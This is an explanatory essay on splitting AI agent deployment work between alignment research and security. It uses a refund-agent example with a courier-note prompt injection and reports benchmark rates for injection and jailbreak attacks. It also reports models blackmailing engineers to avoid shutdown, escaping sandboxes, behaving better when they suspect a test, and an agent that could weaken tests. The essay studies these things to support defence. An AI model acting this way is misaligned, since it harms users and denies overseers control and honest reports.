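# Alignment research and operational security: who does what when an AI system is deployed

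## The two professions and the parts of a deployed AI system

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI model's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Operational security is the work of keeping a running system secure by controlling who and what has access to it, isolating its parts, monitoring it, and responding when something goes wrong. (The phrase also has an older, narrower military sense, hiding one's plans from an enemy.) Any organisation that deploys an AI system needs both, and mostly needs different people to do them. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two fields that grew up apart and still rely on different expertise and methods.

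The separation has begun to matter more because of agents. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending email, over many steps. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this cycle until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. A chatbot that goes wrong usually produces bad text, but an agent can delete files, and an outsider who steers it can use whatever access it has.

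### Four layers

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that files the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the company's software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. This process involves a model, a harness, infrastructure and an organisation. Other authors divide the system differently (Anthropic counts tools as a separate component and leaves out the organisation), but this division is useful because it roughly matches who can change what.

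The model produces the plan and the words. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so only someone who holds the weights can retrain it. For most commercial models, that means the developer. Anthropic, for instance, puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing over assuming. Some developers also train in a ranking of instructions, so that the model follows the operator's rules when text from a stranger conflicts with them. Such training is part of model-level safety work, which covers anything that changes or measures the model's own behaviour. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a model or agent somebody else built, can pick a different model but usually cannot alter the one it has. The exception is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further.

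The harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A model by itself only produces text. The harness turns "submit this expense" into a call to the expense software and returns the reply to the model. In Anthropic's example, the harness might include instructions for Claude to flag anything over a hundred dollars and never to submit without the user's confirmation. If an engineer puts the confirmation rule only in the instructions, it works as long as the model complies. Code that blocks every submission until the user clicks a button enforces the rule even if the model doesn't comply.

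Model developers, specialist vendors and deployers all build harnesses, and the choice of harness affects how well and how safely an agent works. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on a standard coding test on its own and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. Liu concludes that anyone assessing a deployed agent has to assess the model and harness as a pair. Developers and deployers also add safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests or actions. Some writers use "safeguard" for any protective measure.

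The infrastructure sits below the harness and consists of the machines the agent runs on, the networks it can reach, and the credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) it can use. The deployer's engineers and security staff usually control these, or a cloud provider does so on their behalf. Their best-known safeguard is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep whatever runs inside it from reaching anything else.

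Prompt injection shows most clearly what this layer can do. In a prompt injection, an agent reads text in a document, web page or message and wrongly follows it as an instruction. An email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of large AI developers, points out that the same injection does little harm inside a tight sandbox with few tools, but could leak a company's data if the agent can read the whole file system and use stored credentials. The brief lists models and harnesses among the parts whose failures are hard to predict, and says the execution environment and tool access suit conventional, fixed controls. It also recommends the harness as a natural place for logging and enforcement, which is a little at odds with that grouping.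 Both descriptions are fair, because the harness's code is fairly predictable but what the model sends through it is not.

The last part is the organisation that runs the agent. Its managers decide which job the agent gets, which data it may see, which actions need approval and who is accountable when it fails. Engineering can't settle these questions. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry project, wants exactly one accountable party for every component. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) works through a case in which a prompt injection gets past a customer-service chatbot's protections and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model's provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it. The cloud platform is responsible for isolating its customers from one another, and the application's developer for the input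 checks and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and keeping an incident plan. All four parties have repairs to make after the failure, but only the model provider's have much to do with training a model.

### Where the two fields came from

Computer security grew out of protecting machines and data from people who want to break in. Its classic goals are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read restricted data), integrity (nobody can tamper with the data or the system) and availability (the system stays up). Security researchers brought this outlook to their first work on machine learning. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on inputs crafted to fool a classifier and on poisoned training data, at a time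 when a model was a component that did one narrow task, such as fraud detection.

Alignment began with a worry about systems that did not exist yet. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the field to discussions from the mid-2000s onwards about hypothetical machines of general or superhuman intelligence: what such a machine would pursue, and whether people could control it. In 2016 the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, brought the concern down to ordinary machine learning and to accidents, such as harmful side effects. A typical accident of this kind is reward hacking, earning a high score on a task by a route its designers did not intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is an environment free of mess, and which achieves this by disabling its own vision so that it finds none. Nobody attacked the robot.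 It did what its designers had rewarded, which was not what they wanted. (Whose wishes should count, the developer's, the user's or society's, is a question that definitions of alignment tend to leave open.)

Because of these origins, the two fields measure failure differently, and Qi and colleagues are useful on this difference. If L(θ, x) is the harm that a model with weights θ causes in situation x, safety work typically tries to make the average of L small over the situations that arise in ordinary use. Security work tries to make the maximum of L small, because an adversary gets to choose x. A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million tries is negligible by the first measure but may be fatal by the second, since an attacker who controls the route can trigger it every time.

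Safety and security researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same protection. Safety researchers consider a filter successful if it stops most accidental harm, while security researchers will largely dismiss it once somebody finds a single attack that gets through. Qi and colleagues hold that both conclusions can be right, and that problems arise when people hear only one of them. In Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model, they found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security", none of the five about AI security.

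Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail as an adversary would, but the two professions may use the term differently. In cybersecurity, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the aim is to stage a realistic attack and find out whether an organisation detects it and responds. People who test language models mostly use the term for finding prompts that draw harmful output from the model. A company that announces it has "red-teamed" its agent may have done either, and the second does not test whether its staff would notice a break-in.

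### "Safety" and "security"

People disagree about what "safety" and "security" mean, so assigning safety to alignment researchers and security to security engineers does not clearly divide the work.

Lin and colleagues draw the cleanest distinction between AI safety and AI security, dividing them by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to see whether noise has garbled anything. An enemy on the line can alter the message and attach a new checksum to match, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. The danger in both cases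 is a corrupted message, but the tools are different. Later papers have adopted these definitions, including the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026).

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security mainly by the direction of the harm, rather than by intent. Safety covers harm the system does to the world, and security covers harm done to the system from outside. The two tests often agree, but they give different answers when, say, a user tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. By intent, this is a security matter because there is an attacker. By direction, the explosion is a safety matter because the possible victims are outside the system, but the broken guardrail is still a security failure, even if the instructions turn out to be useless.

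Others define safety much more broadly. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which includes much of what Lin and colleagues would call security. It limits security to resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Some writers in the security community instead treat safety as a part of security. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) complain that the two terms are still defined inconsistently. They define each term separately, but then shorten the name of the whole framework to "AI Security Framework".

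The confusion causes practical problems. The US National Science Foundation ran a programme on safe learning systems that expressly excluded research on securing them against adversaries, so a researcher who took "safety" in the broad sense would have applied for funding the programme did not offer. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). This had already complicated talks on nuclear technology, where the United States found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques that might expose its own weak points. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes separate Chinese terms for engineers to use.

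A settled vocabulary would tell an organisation who should do what only up to a point. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) gives the example of a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An agent might break the rule by mistake or because a fraudster persuaded it to. The rule counts as a safety requirement if the concern is mistakes and as a security requirement if the concern is fraud, but the engineer who builds the check writes the same code in both cases.

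An agent that gets around a restriction with no attacker involved is harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries: hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders. By their definitions, this agent has a misaligned objective and is a safety problem. But Gekker and colleagues count containing potentially malicious agents as part of AI security, because the techniques come from information security. Both classifications are reasonable, since the first is based on the cause of the problem and the second on the methods used to stop it. However, an organisation that assigns work by cause alone could give the problem to people with no experience configuring networks.

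### Three meanings of "AI security"

Even people who distinguish "AI security" from AI safety use the term in more than one way. One meaning is protecting model weights. The weights are the product of billions of dollars of research, and anyone who steals a copy has the model, so developers worry about foreign intelligence services as well as criminals.

It can also mean protecting systems that contain AI, wherever they run. Here the asset may be a customer database or an inbox, and the attacker reaches it through prompt injection, false entries planted in an agent's memory, or a compromised tool. The Frontier Model Forum uses "agent security" in this sense and explicitly excludes criminals' use of agents to attack others.

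That excluded case belongs to another meaning, protecting people from AI. Examples include finding out whether a model makes cyberattacks easier and treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. The British government used this meaning when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Gekker and colleagues include all three meanings in one definition, along with the use of AI to strengthen cyber defence, but they mostly leave out the wider national-security strategy. The experts they consulted ranked a standard vocabulary ninth among the field's most cost-effective priorities.

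Operational security for a deployed agent mainly means protecting a system that contains AI. A company that trains its own models also needs to protect the weights. An expert in one kind of protection may know little about the other, so a job advertisement that asks for "AI security" experience can be ambiguous.

Definitions leave three questions unanswered. How do alignment work and security work differ, task by task, when somebody deploys an agent? Can alignment researchers do the security work themselves, given how few people have trained in both fields? How do organisations actually divide the work between the two?

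## Working out what can go wrong

Before anyone trains a model for a job or decides what it may access, somebody has to work out how the deployment could fail. Security engineers write a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, who might attack it, and what those attackers can do. Safety engineers use methods from industries like aviation and chemical processing to do a hazard analysis, which starts from the harm the system might cause, whether or not anybody attacks it. Alignment researchers plan evaluations to measure how often the model misbehaves.

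Suppose an online shop deploys a customer-service agent with two tools. One takes an order number and returns the items, the price, the customer's address and any note the customer left for the courier. The other takes an order number, an amount and a destination account, and issues a refund. The shop instructs the agent to refund the price paid, within 30 days of delivery, to the card used for the order. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a day.

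### The threat model

OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from an online community of software security specialists, suggests starting with four questions from the security author Adam Shostack: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. Most of the skill lies in answering the second question, which engineers usually break into smaller ones.

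They begin with assets, the things worth protecting. The shop's assets include its money, its customers' addresses and order histories, and the credential that lets the agent make payments. In a guide to threat modelling for AI, Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as users' trust, and advises them to decide early what the system must never do. The shop might decide that the agent must never send money to an account that did not pay for the order.

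The next step is to list the adversaries and what each can do. A dishonest customer can type anything into the chat. A stalker may want an address rather than money. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, lists five parties to a typical deployment who have reason to distrust one another: the model's provider, the sources of its training data, its customers, the suppliers of outside data and the operators of outside systems that the model calls. If someone is left off the list, the engineers won't defend against them. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, assumes that users are trustworthy and that only outside content is hostile. This makes sense for a personal assistant, but a shop that assumed the same would overlook the most obvious thief, a customer asking for money the shop doesn't owe.

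Entry points are the places where an attacker can interact with the system, as OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling* explains. The chat box is one, and so is the courier note, which is easier to forget. A customer can write an instruction in the courier note to refund the order to another account, and the agent will read it weeks later when it looks up the order.

A trust boundary separates parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust, so engineers check whatever crosses it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) draws one for agents much like the shop's. Its adversary controls content but not code, and wants, for example, a refund to their own account. The tools sit inside the boundary, and the model sits outside it as an untrusted reader of possibly hostile text. The paper assumes that injection will sometimes work, and studies whether the surrounding software would then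 carry out the refund. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also treats the model's output as untrusted, but counts the weights among the components on which the whole system's security depends. These positions are compatible, because tampering with the weights would be a disaster, but an attacker can also influence the model's output without altering them.

Finally, the engineers ask how much damage a successful attack could do. If the refund tool accepts any account and any amount, a thief with a script could drain the shop's refund balance. If the lookup tool accepts any order number, the thief could try each number in turn and collect every customer's address. The team then decides whether to reduce, remove, transfer (to an insurer, say) or accept each threat.

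### The hazard analysis

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how probable and how severe the harm is. One method for finding hazards, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers parts that work correctly but interact badly, as well as broken parts. The analyst lists unacceptable losses and the hazards that lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. In the shop, the agent controls refunds, a support manager controls the agent, and reports go back to the manager.

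The analyst then goes through every control action and asks how it could be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives the possibilities: a controller may take the action when it should not, omit it when it is needed, take it too early or too late, or get its duration or content wrong. Applied to "issue a refund", the list produces quite a varied set of failures:

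- The agent pays for an item that doesn't qualify.
- It refuses a customer who is entitled to the money, perhaps because the customer's English confuses it.
- It pays before the parcel has come back.
- It refunds the whole order when only one item was faulty.

The manager's action, "suspend the agent", belongs in the analysis too. If the refund report arrives weekly, the manager may suspend the agent six days too late.

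Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a coding agent inside an AI developer and found a similar problem with the command to shut the agent down. Staff might give the command after the agent had done the damage, because the warning was stuck in a queue or approval took too long.

Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for harm caused by normal variation in how work is done. In their scenario, exceptions to permissions accumulate, somebody removes alert rules that have never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers has more code to review. Each change is reasonable, but together they leave fewer working checks. A model upgrade can also weaken monitoring suddenly, because staff tuned it to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues worked from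 public documents and did not confirm that any of this happens in practice, so a developer should treat their results as a list of things to check.

Analysts often rank the hazards they find. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* provides a template, adapted from a US military standard, with four grades of severity and five of frequency. Before launch, the shop would largely be guessing at the frequencies, but after a few months it could fill in many of them from complaints and refund logs. Khlaaf concedes that estimating failure probabilities for AI systems is an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

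### The alignment evaluation plan

An alignment researcher would try to estimate some of those frequencies by testing the model. The test plan names a behaviour, describes scenarios in which it might appear, and specifies how many times to run each one and what counts as a failure. Repetition is necessary because many models don't always respond to the same input in the same way. For the refund agent, the researcher might measure how often it bends the 30-day rule for an angry customer, or tells a customer that a refund has gone through after the payment tool has returned an error. These tests measure propensity, what a model tends to do, rather than capability, what it can do.

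If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. So a thousand trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to 30 failures a day at 10,000 conversations a day. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the researcher would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result applies to the shop only if the test conversations resemble the real ones. Carlucci and colleagues consider propensity evaluations still too immature to supply reliable numbers for a quantitative model of losing control of an AI system.

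### What each method catches

The table shows how the three methods would handle seven failures of the refund agent if a competent team used each method only to answer its usual question.

| Failure | Threat model | Hazard analysis | Alignment evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer lies about a broken item | Yes | Yes, as a refund that is not due | Only if the scenarios include liars |
| A courier note redirects a refund | Yes | The wrong payment, but perhaps not the cause | Only if the scenarios include injections |
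| The agent announces a refund that failed | No, there is no attacker | Yes | Yes, with a rate |
| The agent refuses an entitled customer | No, there is no attacker | Yes | Yes, with a rate |
| The shop's policy pays before goods come back | Yes, as a route for fraud | Yes | No, the agent is following its instructions |
| The manager learns of a problem too late | Partly, for attacks | Yes | No, the model is not at fault |
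| A thief steals the payment credential and bypasses the agent | Yes | Possibly not | No |

Hazard analysis does well here partly because its categories are so broad. The category "a refund goes to the wrong account" covers the courier note, but an analyst who has never seen a prompt injection might assume the cause was a typing error and add a check for mistyped account numbers.

The early-payment policy is a different kind of failure. An agent that follows bad instructions will pass an evaluation that compares its conduct with those instructions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system may operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to hazards.

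### Does the AI field confuse these methods?

In engineering terms, aligning a system with what people want is meeting a requirement. Safety engineers also ask what harm the system could do while meeting its requirements. For instance, a designer may require a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane line if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Khlaaf argues that developers who treat alignment as safety skip these safety requirements.

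Khlaaf objects that threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, while much of the worry about AI concerns what the system does to them. Khlaaf adds that the scoring schemes security teams use are subjective and rank vulnerabilities instead of harms. The paper proposes making hazard analysis the main framework, treating threats as one kind of hazard, and repeating the analysis for each application, much as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

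The refund agent example supports much of this. An alignment evaluation alone would miss the bad refund policy, and a threat model limited to attackers would miss the customers who are wrongly refused. Khlaaf is also right that hazards should be assessed for a specific application, since nobody could list the hazards of this language model without knowing that it can move money.

The claim about threat modelling has weakened since Khlaaf's 2023 paper, because practitioners have extended the method. Microsoft tells teams to include accidents with no malicious party, such as users accepting a wrong answer because the design makes errors hard to spot, and OWASP also mentions accidents. But Microsoft's main examples are user mistakes, and neither guide has an equivalent of STPA's review of every control action, which is how the analyst found the refund paid too early.

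Treating threats as a kind of hazard also creates a difficulty, because the template requires a frequency and an attacker can change it at will. Microsoft objects to multiplying impact by likelihood for a related reason. In a global service, something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, so a low likelihood gives false comfort. Microsoft would use impact to decide what to work on first and likelihood to choose the kind of response, with human review for rare, severe failures and automated controls for frequent ones. Counting failures per day instead of per interaction would avoid this error without giving up the multiplication, but with an attacker there may be no stable rate to count.

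### Average case and worst case in numbers

The refund agent's worst-case harm can be far greater than its average harm. Suppose a certain wording persuades the agent to pay a stranger 1% of the time, and ordinary customers use that wording once in 10,000 conversations. The agent then fails in one in a million ordinary conversations, or one bad refund every hundred days. An evaluation built from typical conversations would almost certainly miss this failure. But a thief who knows the wording will use it every time, succeed in 1% of attempts, and can keep trying.

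If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300. Whether one success is enough depends on the worst case in the threat model, and it is enough if the thief can make a single refund as large as they like.

In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. Model developers and deployers can therefore reduce the same risk in different ways. Better training that cut p from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the thief's chance over 100 attempts to 9.5%. Locking the thief out after ten attempts, without changing the model, would reduce it to 9.6%. Deployers can add such a limit in their own software, though a determined thief will open more accounts.

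The independence assumption often fails. The 1% might be an average over a hundred shops' agents, one of which always falls for the trick while the others never do. A thief who picked one of these agents at random and tried 100 times would then have a 1% chance of success, not 63%. Smaller differences between targets also make the formula overstate the average chance of breaking into any one of them, though by less. Attackers who learn from each refusal have a better chance than the formula predicts, because their later attempts improve. Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because the model still has the earlier ones in its context and may become more or less likely to comply. The 63% is a useful reference point, but the real figure could be well above or below it.

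### The "security mindset"

People have long argued over whether alignment researchers should think like security engineers. A "security mindset" is the habit of asking how somebody could make a system fail, instead of how it is supposed to work. The Arbital article *AI safety mindset* compares designing a machine smarter than its designers to cryptography. In both cases, the designers have to allow for something clever that may exploit a flaw they missed.

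Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, went further, arguing that the two fields face basically the same problems. To work in the real world, an AI system has to keep working when adversaries tamper with its inputs, code or rewards. If a system has a serious flaw that might someday cause a failure by itself, an adversary will probably trigger it sooner. On this view, alignment researchers get early practice from security problems and should not avoid a problem because it sounds like ordinary security.

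Some researchers who replied to Christiano doubted that adversaries would always be the first to trigger a failure. A model might misbehave only when its input contains a password that no outsider knows, or only on an input that an attacker lacks the computing power to find. Others noted that working out in detail what people value has no close parallel in security. Christiano answered that a gap between a machine's values and its users' is most likely to cause trouble in a situation that an adversary has set up. Christiano also doubted that working out detailed values was the critical problem, as long as people could keep effective control of the system.

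A more basic objection is that machine learning does not behave like computer security. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, points out that larger models tend to be more robust, and that engineers can swap neighbouring layers of some models with little loss of performance, whereas swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Pope adds that no one would recommend a security mindset for raising children. Pope also argues that training has no adversary. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt, but a training technique that produces good values 99% of the time will keep doing so because nothing in training adapts to defeat it.

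One commenter on Pope's post replied that parents of small children do childproof their homes. A more serious reply was that training is a search for a program that scores well, and that program may be intelligent even if the search is not. Whoever chooses the training objective and data therefore has to ask what kind of program could score well on them. Pope accepted that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed, but how easily training produces one remained in dispute.

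*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, published in 2023 by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives another reason to doubt the claim that training has no adversary. Some alignment methods use a helper model to judge the main model. If training rewards the main model for high ratings from the helper, it can reward outputs that exploit the helper's mistakes, even if nobody intends it. The "adversary" may simply be gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the main model's weights, though it is much less resourceful than a human attacker, who can change tactics.

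The disagreement matters less for a deployed agent than it might seem. Pope says that some users will try to make a model misbehave, and that ChatGPT's training held up in most ordinary conversations but soon failed against a clever prompter. An agent that is right 99% of the time may serve the shop's honest customers well, but the other 1% is enough for thieves to exploit.

### When the model may be the adversary

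So far the adversaries have been people. *What Guides the Agent?* makes the usual assumption that the agent is "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it doesn't set out to break its user's goals but may fall for an injection. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the adversary is the model itself, either misaligned or completely under an attacker's control, and it knows all the available actions and the rules that check them. The paper concludes that neither alignment training nor a second AI model acting as judge is enough for control. This conclusion follows from the assumption, not from measurements of a real model, but assuming a hostile model is a useful way to test the rest of the design. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), allows for both possibilities. It calls for training to make the model aligned,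 and for monitoring and access control to limit the harm if training fails.

Each analysis changes if the analysts suspect the model itself. In the threat model, the adversary is already inside the system with valid credentials, so it no longer needs an entry point. Hazard analysts can keep STPA's list of unsafe actions, because an action such as a wrong refund is unsafe whatever its cause. FRAM is less suitable because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. Evaluation results become harder to trust, since a model that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. Many failures may also occur at once, because the 10,000 daily conversations go to copies of one model, and a hostile tendency in one copy is probably present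 in all of them.

If the shop's engineers have already put the model outside the trust boundary, and the refund tool pays only the original card, a hostile model can do little more than one misled by a prompt injection. It could still give refunds too freely or reveal addresses. The difference between the two is much larger for an AI developer whose agents write code. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an agent's work gradually enters the tests and documentation that reviewers use to judge its later work. A hostile agent could deliberately weaken those tests.

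## Training the model to behave, and how far that protects a deployed system

Once a team knows how a deployment could fail, someone can try to train the model to make those failures less likely. This job belongs most clearly to alignment researchers. The shop with the refund agent can't retrain its model, so it has to use published tests to judge how much protection each available model offers.

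### How training changes a model's tendencies

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but no settled way of behaving. The developer then trains it on examples of good conduct and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a second model trained to predict which of two answers people tend to prefer. For an agent that writes code, the grader may be a program that runs the code and checks the result.

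If R(x, y) is the score for doing y in situation x, training adjusts the model's weights to make the average of R large over the training situations. Reward hacking occurs when behaviour the developer didn't want also raises R. Because the average covers only the training situations, a high average doesn't determine how the model behaves in other situations, which depends on how it generalises.

Alignment training can fail in situations it did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe tests from 2025 in which models from across the industry, including Claude 4, faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. This had been enough for a chatbot, but Anthropic found that it did not carry over to agents. When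 its researchers ran a scaled-down version of the training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly before levelling off.

Researchers measure tendencies like this mostly by simulating scenarios, as in the evaluation plan for the refund agent. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran such simulations on models from six developers, including its own (Anthropic, 2026).

The results can change a lot from one model to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic deliberately weakened. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%.

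Even 3.1% is more than 50 scenarios. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected a test, and this suspicion may have improved its behaviour. Simulations can also miss a problem. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had seen no sign of misalignment that severe in its pre-release audits. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, such as a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no legitimate solution.

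### Training against prompt injection

Prompt injection is hard to train away because a model receives its instructions and the other text it reads in the same form. The user's request, the operator's rules and a stranger's email all reach it as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). The harness can label each part with its origin, but the model has only a learned tendency to respect the labels.

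To strengthen that tendency, a developer builds training tasks in which a web page or tool result contains a hostile instruction, and rewards the model for finishing the user's task without following it. The developer has to keep adding new attacks, some written by people and the rest by other models, because a model that has seen only old ones may learn little more than their wording. The training also has to include harmless instructions. Users often ask an agent to follow the steps in a setup guide, and a model that ignored every instruction in a file would be secure but unable to do such tasks.

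Testers usually measure a model's resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. They also report how often an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of tries, or in how many scenarios at least one attempt works. These figures can differ greatly for the same model, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

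### The published rates

Public competitions supply many of the attacks. In one, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan, a security firm that runs such competitions, turns the attacks that work on many models into a benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the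 time against most of the others.

These rates are far lower than those of late 2025, although Gray Swan used a different test then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for a hundred would have been about 99%, so some targets were probably much harder than others.

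The rates also depend heavily on the test. In July, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Even the ranking of models can change, so a deployer who has seen only one test could easily pick the wrong model. OpenAI tested the three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) against malicious instructions hidden in outside content. Luna did best, with an average success rate for attackers of 2.94%, and Sol did worst, with 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Luna did worst of the three (43.9% within 15 attempts) and Sol did best (20.0%).

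A more serious weakness of benchmarks is that their attacks stay the same while defences improve, whereas real attackers adapt. Anthropic warns in both system cards that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence. It cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which describes how stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap for jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to get forbidden output from the model. The study tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three other models checked every apparent success. Fixed attacks worked at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Most of the remaining failures came from attacks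 that adapted to the model's replies, and those that worked tended to do so early.

For prompt injection, Anthropic uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan called Shade, which learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against older Claude models and then runs it on the new ones. The September card reports these results for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Attempts | Successes without injection defences | Successes with injection defences |
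|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, Shade | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
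| Browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The defences in the last column are separate from the model's training. A probe inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. In the browsing test, a classifier also blocked dangerous actions.

In the second row, the probe cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios, down from 38. The probe would protect a user from most of the attacks encountered in ordinary browsing. It would barely hinder an attacker who can try 200 times, unless the failed attempts alerted a person or locked the attacker out.

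Anthropic calls the stronger Shade a "highly permissive threat model", because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about a company's private agent, but it is less reassuring for a popular product, because an attacker can open an account and rehearse on their own copy. Anthropic also points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it.

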